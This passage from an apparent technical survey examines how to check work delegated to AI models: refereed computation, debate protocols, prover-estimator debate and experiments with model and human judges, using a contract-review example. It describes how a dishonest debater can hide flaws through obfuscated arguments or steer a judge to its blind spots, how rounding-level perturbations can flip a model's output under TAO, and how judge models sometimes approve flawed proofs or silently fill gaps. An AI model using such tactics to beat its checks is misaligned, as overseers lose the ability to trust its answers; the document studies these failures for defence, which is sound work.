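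- If the hashes of an input differ, the referee checks which one matches the saved state or the earlier operation that produced the input.
- If only the hashes of the output differ, the referee runs the operation itself.

Even the largest operation in most language models can be split into pieces that need only tens of megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The search also works for a model's reply, with forward passes in place of training steps.

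Verde requires honest servers to get identical bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. In a matrix product, the GPU can still compute many entries at once, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another, which makes less use of the GPU. The table shows how much longer the work took with RepOps than with standard software.

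| Model | GPU | Added time, running the model | Added time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

If the overhead for the contract job were 98%, two servers would cost about $63, compared with $16 for one server without the overhead. The real cost would probably be higher, because the overhead was measured using 32-bit numbers on both sides, and commercial servers save time by using 16 bits or fewer. The published version of RepOps also works only on a single GPU, and a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs many.

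Arun and colleagues compared refereed delegation with proofs that took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. Sable and FlashProve have since reduced that to between 41 and 94 times. Refereed delegation takes roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary run, still 10 to 20 times less than these newer proofs, but unlike a proof, it needs an honest server.

### Checking only when someone objects

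Running every job twice is wasteful if disputes are rare. In an optimistic scheme, one server does the work, commits to the result and puts down a deposit. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time. The two sides go through the search only if there is a challenge, and the loser pays a penalty. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, work this way, with a program on the blockchain as referee.

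*TAO* applies refereed disputes to neural networks without requiring servers to produce identical bits. It first runs the model on several types of GPU to measure how much each operation's result normally varies. A challenger reruns the model and objects only if its results differ from the server's by more than that. A search then repeatedly splits the disputed part into several pieces and continues with the first piece whose difference exceeds the limit, until one operation remains.

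There are two ways to judge that operation. One compares the difference with the largest error that rounding could cause in theory, which takes little computation but is lenient. In tests on Qwen3-8B, adding errors within this limit let attackers change the model's next token to one of their choice in up to 2.4% of attempts. The other way uses measured limits, which are 100 to 1,000 times tighter. No attack succeeded against them, even when they were made three times looser. But applying them requires a committee to rerun the operation and vote, so this last step again depends on an honest majority.

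When nobody challenges an answer, TAO adds 0.3% to the time Qwen3-8B takes to produce it. The contract job would then cost little more than $16, plus whatever the vendor charges for locking up a deposit. The owner can't rely on the answers until the challenge period ends. The saving also depends on other people being willing to rerun the model, which they may stop doing when cheating is rare, as the previous section explained.

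### Two competing parties and one expensive question

In the methods above, the referee can repeat any disputed step, but sometimes the correct answer comes from an oracle that is too expensive to consult often. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) gives the example of two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking each prediction takes a laboratory experiment. A weak learner must determine which model is better with help from two powerful provers, at least one of which is honest.

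In the contract job, suppose two models give different answers for 50 of the 1,000 contracts. Only these 50 can show which model is more accurate. The agent asks two vendors, each promoting its own model, to list the correct answers for the 50. If the lists differ, the agent picks one contract on which they differ and pays the human reviewer $10 to read it. It then discards the list that was wrong about that contract and scores both models with the other list.

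The problem is harder when there are too many possible inputs to list and the models rarely disagree, because a random sample may contain no disagreements. Canetti and colleagues solve this with another halving procedure. One prover states a total over all inputs, such as the number on which the models disagree, and the totals for the two halves. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, and the other prover points to it. With 2^20 inputs, 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single input that the learner can check itself. Sumcheck needs random challenges to catch a false total, but this procedure does not, because the opposing prover can identify which half's total is false. The learner uses totals checked this way to draw a fair sample of the inputs on which the models disagree.

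The main result is that, for any ε above zero, the learner can choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, with only a small probability of failure. The learner asks the oracle one question, and the number of messages grows with 1/ε² and a fixed power of the input's length. With ε = 0.1, if the better model errs on one input in a million, the learner can be confident of choosing one that errs on at most 1.1 in a million. With only one prover, the learner would have to ask the oracle about almost every input for the same guarantee.

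The honest prover does most of the computation. In general, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable under standard assumptions about hard problems. The learner also has to know how likely each input is. The proof assumes that one prover is honest throughout. If both vendors lie about some of the 50 contracts, exposing one lie does not make the other vendor's list reliable. Canetti and colleagues suggest that such protocols often still work when the provers merely have opposing interests, but their theorem does not cover this case.

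### When to vote and when to use a referee

A vote works on any answers that the delegator can compare, including legal judgments and replies from closed models. It requires most of the voters to be right and their errors to be reasonably independent. A refereed dispute needs only one honest server, no matter how many are dishonest. However, the delegator must specify the computation exactly, and the servers must disclose their traces on request.

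Voting and refereed disputes also catch different faults. If the promised model misreads a contract, two honest servers running it will return the same wrong answer, so the referee will have no dispute to settle. A vote among different models may correct the mistake. If a supplier bribes two of three vendors, their false answer will win a vote, but in a refereed dispute, where all three are assigned the same computation, the honest vendor can expose it.

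*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) tries to narrow down disagreements between answers in a similar way. Its system compares the reasoning behind several attempts at a question, finds claims that contradict each other, and has a verifier check up to three of them. If the question is about a contract, one attempt might state that clause 14.2 applies and another that a schedule suspends it. The verifier sees the two claims and the text around them, but not the final answers or the vote count, so the majority cannot sway it. However, the verifier has to judge the disputed claim by reading and can get it wrong, whereas a referee in a dispute over arithmetic repeats the step.

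## Debate protocols and what they guarantee

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge rules on a single point the two dispute. The judge can be a person or the delegating agent itself. Unlike a referee, the judge may have to decide a question of meaning, such as whether a sentence in a contract applies to a particular customer.

### One round on a contract

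Suppose the large model answers "no" for one of the 1,000 contracts, and the agent pays a second large model to attack that answer. The second model quotes paragraph 7 of Schedule 3, which lets the owner end the contract on 90 days' notice. The first model replies that clause 2 limits Schedule 3 to hired equipment, while this contract is for cleaning. The second model answers that clause 2 limits only paragraphs 1 to 5. The agent's own model has to read only clause 2. It finds that the second model is right and changes the answer to "yes".

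The debate gives the opponent a reason to look for clauses that the first answer missed, and the agent can easily confirm any that the opponent finds. If a capable opponent searches and finds nothing, the agent still has no proof that the first answer is complete.

At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, an opponent can read all 600 contracts with a "no" answer for about $9.60. If it finds the missed clause in 10 of the 20 false "no" answers and the judge rules correctly, the owner avoids $5,000 in losses. But an opponent that earns money only from successful objections may also object to the 580 correct answers. If the judge wrongly upheld 2% of those objections, the resulting 12 or so false "yes" answers would cost the owner $6,000. The owner can discourage weak objections by charging the opponent for each one that fails.

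### Debate between ideal players

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. They also analysed an idealised version in which a defender claims that the answer to a question is "yes", an opponent claims that it is "no", and a judge reads their messages and picks a winner. The protocol works if whichever side is right has a strategy that beats every strategy the other side could use.

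With ideal players and a judge that runs in polynomial time, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge that inspects only one model's answer can settle only questions in NP, where every "yes" has a short certificate. With one reply from an opponent, the judge can settle questions beyond NP. For example, if the first model falsely claims that no assignment satisfies a logical formula, the opponent can refute it by producing an assignment that does.

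The proof for all of PSPACE repeats such moves. Suppose a program uses 100 bits of memory, which can be in about 10^30 states. A program that finishes never returns to an earlier state, so it takes at most about 10^30 steps. The defender claims that the program ends with "yes" and names the state halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and the opponent says which. As in a refereed dispute, the two keep halving the disputed stretch, and after about 100 rounds the judge checks the single step that remains. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the best play by trying every line of the debate in turn, remembering only the current one.

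The theorem guarantees little about real models. An honest defender has to know the program's state after 5 × 10^29 steps, which is more than any computer can run. Irving and colleagues warned that the theorem leaves out many important considerations. At the time, they had tested debate only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits.

### Why debate works with an oracle

Interactive proofs with a single prover also cover all of PSPACE, so for ordinary programs a second debater doesn't expand the range of questions that can be verified. The second debater makes a difference when the computation consults an oracle, such as a lawyer's judgment or a web search. A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that the 2018 theorem about debate relativizes, but the corresponding theorem about single provers does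 not.

Sumcheck, the basis of the single-prover theorem, evaluates the computation at random points, so it needs a formula for every step. A lawyer can say whether clause 14.2 allows termination, but no formula extends that judgment to random points. Debate doesn't need a formula because the players only narrow the dispute to one step. If that step is a question to the oracle, such as the lawyer, the judge asks the oracle.

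Suppose a program asks an oracle 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A dishonest prover changes one answer, which reverses the result. A verifier that repeats 100 of the questions at random has only a 10% chance of finding the change. A proof that the program counted correctly does not help, because the count is correct for the altered answers. In a debate, an opponent that has asked the same questions identifies the changed answer, and the judge can check it by asking the oracle once.

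*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that this obstacle is general. In the random oracle model (ROM), no single-prover system with short proofs can cover all computations that query the model's idealised hash function. This remains true if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the system only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

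Debate with access to an oracle, such as web search, covers most of a delegator's jobs that involve reading or research. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety, meaning it must still hold when all parties can query the same oracle. The oracle must give the judge the same answers it gives the debaters. A web page can change between the search and the ruling, so the debaters should work from a saved copy.

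### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, remove the need for ideal players. In their model an honest debater needs only polynomial time, while a dishonest one may have unlimited computing power. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The defender carries out the agreed procedure and writes down the full trace.
2. The opponent carries out the same procedure, names one entry in the trace that it considers wrong, and lists the earlier entries on which it depends.
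3. The judge reads only those entries and repeats the step, with a question to the oracle if the step calls for one. The defender wins if the entry is right, and the opponent wins if it is wrong.

If the defender's trace is correct, even an opponent with unlimited computing power cannot find a wrong entry. If the final answer is false, at least one entry doesn't follow from the entries before it, and an honest opponent finds it by running the procedure itself. For a procedure of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T. The judge's time grows with log T and the length of one question, and the number of oracle questions doesn't depend on T.

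The protocol relies on cross-examination. The judge can look up single entries instead of reading the whole trace, and the participants can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. With a language model, questioning a separate copy means asking the question again without the earlier messages. A second protocol uses the halving procedure from the 2018 proof instead of cross-examination. Its judge has to read a full memory state in each round, so the judge's time also grows with the program's memory.

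Suppose each contract has 64 clauses. The agreed procedure is to decide whether each clause lets the owner end the contract early, and whether either clause in each of the 2,016 pairs changes the effect of the other. At 20 tokens each, these 2,080 verdicts cost about 42 cents per contract, or $250 for the 600 contracts with a "no" answer. The opponent's work costs the same amount. If the human reviewer is the judge and charges by length, reading two of the 64 clauses costs about 31 cents. Even with a dispute about every contract, the total is roughly $690, compared with $6,000 for rereading all 600. The procedure would still miss a right that depends on three clauses at once.

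#### Training and use

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend these rules mainly for training. The program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, which worked because a person can easily see who won, even though no human player can tell the program which move to make. Debaters would learn the same way, with human raters settling the disputed steps. The debaters predict what a rater would say instead of asking one.

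The models still debate after training, but no person takes part. The user trusts the defender's answer unless the opponent points out a flaw. If a delegator asks two off-the-shelf models to debate, they follow the same procedure but haven't had the training that is supposed to make honesty the best strategy.

#### Judges who disagree

Human judgments vary, so a further protocol lets the defender state how likely a rater is to give a particular answer. In the researchers' example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out those with clear flaws. The defender states that a rater would call one study flawed with probability 3/4. To make a random draw that neither side can rig, each debater independently picks a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. If they pick 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. This is below 3/4, so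 the review continues as if a rater had called the study flawed. If the opponent disputes the 3/4, the judge asks many raters and compares the share who call the study flawed with 3/4.

The number of ratings the judge needs depends on how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in the raters' opinions. If shifting every probability by up to one percentage point can move the probability of the final result by at most K points, the number is proportional to K². It doesn't grow with the length of the review, but with the constants in the published proof, it is about 20 million even for K = 1. The researchers chose these constants to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far fewer ratings, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

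The main restriction of all these protocols is that the defender has to write out an argument so complete that a person with enough time could check every step.

### Obfuscated arguments

A defender can avoid writing everything down by splitting a claim into parts and expanding only the part that the opponent challenges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this recursive debate. It allows much shorter debates, but a dishonest defender can exploit it.

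Suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. The defender splits the numbers below 10^300 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent picks one range, and the defender splits that range into ten again. After 300 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it divides the original number.

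Both models can quickly determine that the claim is false, because the Miller–Rabin test shows that the number is not prime. But the test does not reveal a factor, and no known method finds one in a reasonable time, so neither model can locate the false step. The opponent has to guess the right range 300 times in a row, so the defender wins almost every time. Different rules could let the opponent show the judge the test result in this example, but other false claims may have no such shortcut.

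Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it emerged in experiments. Doubly-efficient debate prevents the trick by requiring an argument short enough to write out in full, which rules out one with 10^300 checks. This requirement also excludes true claims whose full argument is too long.

### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol proposed in 2025 keeps the debates short but removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. The opponent becomes an estimator that only states how likely each step is to be true, and no longer has to find the false step.

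1. The prover answers the question. The estimator gives its own probability that the answer is "yes", and the prover gets a small initial reward that depends on how far the estimate agrees with it.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. It also bets that the estimator's probability for the claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. The protocol draws true or false for each subclaim from these probabilities and works out what that implies for the claim. The prover gains or loses according to the difference from the earlier probability.
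4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two return to step 2. The stakes rise each time.
5. When the subclaim is small enough, the judge decides it, and the prover's last bet pays according to the difference between this ruling and the estimator's probability.

The game between the prover and the estimator is zero-sum. In the 600-digit example, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 90% probability of being free of factors and say that exactly one contains a factor. Suppose the judge could check the chosen range directly, and the prover bets that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing, because it can profit only from errors that it can locate.

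An honest prover can locate the estimator's errors. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, the prover follows the largest error from subclaim to subclaim. Eventually the estimator must either contradict its earlier estimate or have the judge rule on the subclaim. The stakes rise along the way, so the prover's gain at this last step exceeds its total earlier losses.

#### The stability assumption

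This works only if small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the claim. The researchers call a way of splitting a claim ρ-stable if, at every point in the debate, the claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A sixth of all studies (a quarter of those in favour) would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. The claim that most studies favour the drug is therefore stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

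A "no" for a contract is much less stable because one overlooked clause makes it false. Suppose the prover halves the set of 64 clauses six times, until single clauses remain. At each split, the claim is true only if both halves are free of termination rights, so an error of ε in each half can become 2ε for the whole, and ρ is 2. The researchers estimate that training then needs on the order of 2^6 = 64 debates before lying noticeably changes the payoffs. An opponent that picked clauses at random would need about as many. The method is therefore more useful for claims that rest on much overlapping evidence than for the contract job.

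#### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose an honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable way to split the claim. With d rounds of splitting, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and limits the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so a prover gains nothing by using an unstable argument for a false claim. However, a true claim fails if every argument for it is unstable.

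The researchers derive from this that a well-trained prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The conditions are strict. Guaranteeing 95% correct answers in the contract example, with ρ = 2 and six splits, would require arguments that are stable and answerable for all but about 1 in 12,800 contracts, and training that comes equally close to the best possible play.

The estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it constructs one using the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

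All these figures are averages over many questions. Unlike the soundness error of a classical proof, they do not protect a particular contract against a bribed vendor. The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six researchers found and fixed in the July 2026 version.

### Doing without the second debater

Barbara and colleagues' theorem rules out a single prover for oracle computations in general, but Chen and colleagues found two special cases it does not exclude. One concerns ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The parity of the answers is not robust, because one wrong answer reverses it.

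For a robust computation, the prover records every question to the oracle with its answer and sends the Merkle root of the list. It then gives a short proof that the program, using exactly these answers, produces the claimed output. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and checks each answer by asking the oracle itself. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that every check misses them is at most about 13.5%. If fewer are false, the output is still correct because the computation is robust. For ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 checks, or about 1,400 to bring that chance below one in a million.

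In the other case, the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs to ask only one question. Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 97, and the program asks it about 2, then 3, and so on. The polynomial G(i) = i + 1 gives the i-th question, and F(i) = (i + 1)² gives its answer. The prover commits to both polynomials. The verifier picks a random point u and asks the oracle whether the square of G(u) is F(u). A false F of degree 2 agrees with the true one on at most two of the 97 points, so the check catches it about 98% of the time. A larger field makes the chance of missing it negligible.

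Chen and colleagues also give protocols that resist provers with unlimited computing power. For a fixed soundness error, the verifier needs these numbers of oracle questions:

| Computation | Cheating provers it resists | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, with questions that do not depend on earlier answers | Unlimited computing power | Proportional to 1/ε |
| ε-robust, with questions that build on each other in d levels | Unlimited computing power | Roughly proportional to d/ε |
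| ε-robust, any order of questions | Polynomial time | 2/ε |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 |

#### Robust and fragile questions about the contracts

Some questions about the contract job can be answered correctly even if many of the vendor's answers are wrong. Suppose the owner only wants to know whether at least 300 of the 1,000 contracts can end early, and the vendor lists 400. If the true number were below 300, more than a tenth of the vendor's answers would be false, and the chance that 20 random checks would find no false answer would be less than 12.2%. At $10 each, these checks cost $200.

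The protocol rejects the result at the first mismatch because it assumes that an honest prover can predict the oracle's answers exactly. A model whose answers match the human reviewer's 97% of the time would fail at least one of 20 checks about 46% of the time. The owner would have to tolerate a few mismatches and make more checks to compensate.

One false verdict among 64 clauses can reverse a "no" for a single contract. The redundancy that Chen and colleagues suggest for making computations robust, such as asking several people and taking the majority, doesn't help here by itself. With five opinions on each clause there are 320 answers, and a dishonest prover can reverse the result by putting three false ones on the same clause. The result is therefore safe against only two false answers, or 0.6%, and the formula requires 320 checks, as many as there are answers. Chen and colleagues leave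 open which real tasks are robust, and they have not yet tested their protocols in experiments.

A low-degree oracle doesn't suit human judgment either, because the verifier has to query it at random points that don't correspond to real questions. A fixed database can be turned into such an oracle, since a standard method extends its entries to a polynomial. But the verifier then needs a trusted source that can evaluate this polynomial at any point.

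### What debate assumes about the debaters and the judge

Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two equally able models that have proper incentives to oppose each other, and on one of them telling the truth. The need for equal ability applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater with modest resources can beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole procedure and predict the judge's rulings. A small agent therefore can't save much by hiring a cheap opponent, because if that opponent also overlooks Schedule 3, the false "no" will stand.

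It is harder to ensure that the debaters really oppose each other. A supplier that bribes both vendors can have the opponent concede or deliberately raise a weak objection. Two honest models can also overlook the same clause, and the measurements of correlated errors suggest that better models share more of their mistakes. Debate is still less vulnerable to shared mistakes than voting is. If two of three models overlook a clause, the majority answer is "no", whereas in a debate only one model has to find the clause, because the judge can then read it.

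One assumption behind debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove this for arguments that the honest debater can write out in full and the judge can check step by step. The assumption can fail when the debaters expand only part of the argument, as obfuscated arguments show.

Debate can also fail because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's model, acting as judge, misreads clauses with double negatives, which make up 2% of all clauses, and so is right 98% of the time on a random sample. A dishonest debater can influence which clause the judge sees, and can steer the dispute to a double negative whenever the contract contains one. The judge may then be wrong in most of the disputes that matter. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether their guarantees extend to judges that are wrong about some set of questions.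 A delegator should therefore test its judge on clauses that an opponent has picked to mislead it, because accuracy on a random sample can greatly overstate accuracy in disputes.

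## How well judges, critics and debates work in experiments

A judge that rules correctly nine times in ten can still leave a batch in which a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong, if most of the answers were wrong to begin with. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong before the check. The hit rate h is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate a is the share of right answers that it rejects. As shares of the whole batch, the judge accepts w(1 − h) wrong answers and (1 − w)(1 − a) right ones, so the error rate among accepted answers is

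w(1 − h) / (w(1 − h) + (1 − w)(1 − a))

The factor 1 − h is the share of errors that the judge accepts, written as m in the cost formula in the first section. If h equals a, the judge does no better than rejecting answers at random, and the error rate stays at w.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, give numbers to put into the formula. They had models judge proofs of Olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. Their strictest instruction told gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to assume that a proof is wrong until every step convinces it otherwise. The model found the actual error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs, so h is about 77%. Across the 12 instructions in this test, the false-alarm rate reached 37.3%. With that figure for a, the formula gives:

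| Wrong before the check | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 70% (the share in the test) | 46% |

If the same rates held for the contracts, where 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge would reject 23 wrong answers and about 362 right ones. The human reviewer would charge $3,850 to reread the rejected answers, and the seven errors the judge missed would cost $3,500. The total of about $7,370, before the judge's own fee, is less than the $10,000 for a full review but more than the $6,516 for the earlier plan, in which the reviewer rereads only the "no" answers.

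Rates measured on proofs may not hold for contracts, so the owner should measure h and a on the job itself. The model gets too few of the 200 test contracts wrong to estimate h, but the owner can create more wrong answers by altering correct ones, such as by changing a "yes" to a "no". With 100 altered answers, the measured hit rate would usually be within about eight percentage points of the true one. However, the model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

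### One model checking another's work

In Naik and colleagues' study, models given ordinary grading instructions and no reference solution had a balanced accuracy (the average of h and 1 − a) ranging from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models raised about as many false alarms as the leading ones but accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often. Sometimes they repeated the faulty step and approved it, and sometimes they filled a gap in the proof with their own argument without reporting the gap.

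The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. One prompt that demanded step-by-step grading led models to reject many correct proofs, and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues then ran each small model 12 times on every proof, with eight different instructions, and accepted the proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A delegator limited to a small judge can therefore close some of the gap with larger models by calling the judge more times.

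*LemmaBench* (2026) directly measures the error rate among accepted answers in research-level mathematics. Human experts agreed with only 67–83% of the proofs that a model judge had accepted, so between a sixth and a third were wrong. The strictest judge, GPT-5, accepted GPT-5's own proofs of 29.6% of the lemmas. If 67–83% of those proofs were correct, GPT-5 proved 20–25% of the lemmas. The judges also rejected some proofs over slips that a mathematician would ignore, so a few of the rejected proofs may have been sound.

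Part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of grading. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that well.

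Newer models make some of these errors less often. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test in which models are asked to prove false statements. When the test first appeared in March, models regularly claimed to have found a proof. On the August version, GPT-6 Astra did so in none of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. This lowers w for such tasks, but a delegator still needs to know h and a for its own judge.

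Judges also respond to features unrelated to correctness. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found that model judges were swayed by the order of the answers and favoured longer answers and their own. A delegator can counter the order effect by asking again with the answers swapped, and the length effect by setting a word limit. A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to remove. Even a judge from another company may share the subcontractor's mistakes, as the measurements of correlated errors showed.

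In Elasky and colleagues' own tests, judges that read a model's confident defence of its answer also became more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right.

### The first experiments with model debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo were given a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and debated a question about it for three rounds, each arguing for one of two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the arguments but not the story, and software marked which quotations came from the story. In a baseline called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

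| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right about 92.5% of the time, so debate closed most of the gap between judges with and without access to it. When debaters picked the most persuasive of several arguments, judges became more accurate, but when consultants did the same, judges became less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training a model to debate copies of itself also made the judge more accurate.

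The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked information that a verified quotation can supply, so the result is weak evidence about a judge that has the whole text and still cannot tell who is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this second situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

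The contract job has elements of both situations. An opponent that quotes paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 shows the agent a passage it had overlooked, which is the kind of help that worked best in 2024. But the agent also needs skill to decide whether clause 2 limits that paragraph, and a quotation does not provide that skill.

### When a critic helps a judge that lacks skill

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with newer models. A strong model solved a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires inferring the rule behind patterns in coloured grids. A critic, another copy of the strong model, stated whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was right. In the baseline, there was no critic, and the solver defended its answer.

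The gains below are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
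| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (within chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (within chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. A delegator can test for both conditions beforehand on tasks with known answers.

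In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the false-alarm rate. If a critic raised the hit rate on the contracts by 10 points, the judge would catch three more of the 30 errors, saving $1,500. Critiquing every answer once would cost about $18 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices.

One critique is also enough, at least for checking finished answers. When Elasky and colleagues left out all later speeches, the successful judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. On the programming tasks, a second solver defending its own answer did not help as much as the critic, so the gain did not come simply from more text or computation.

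Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the first Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler instruction. The tasks also had answers that a program could check. Elasky and colleagues report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the same three pairings also improved in mathematics, but none of this work covers legal or other open-ended questions.

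Very weak judges may do better if their advisers cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements step by step and give the judge what they agree on. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The comparison covers one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation removes the protection that debate offers against a bribed adviser, because the judge sees no objection once one adviser concedes.

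Some reported gains may come from faulty measurement. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairs of judges discussed their verdicts for up to three rounds, and the accuracy of the tiny model Qwen3-1.7B appeared to rise by about 30 points when its partner was much stronger. But the software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't keep the original replies, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the discussion and how much from replies that became readable.

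### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, one false, and then chose again after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a session with a single adviser. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

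Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain could be a return to that level. When several people's votes were combined, with more weight for confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

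Among people who had read a debate, including the discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments were right. This rose to 75% for judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. An owner who accepts only confident judgments therefore gets fewer errors but has to settle most cases another way.

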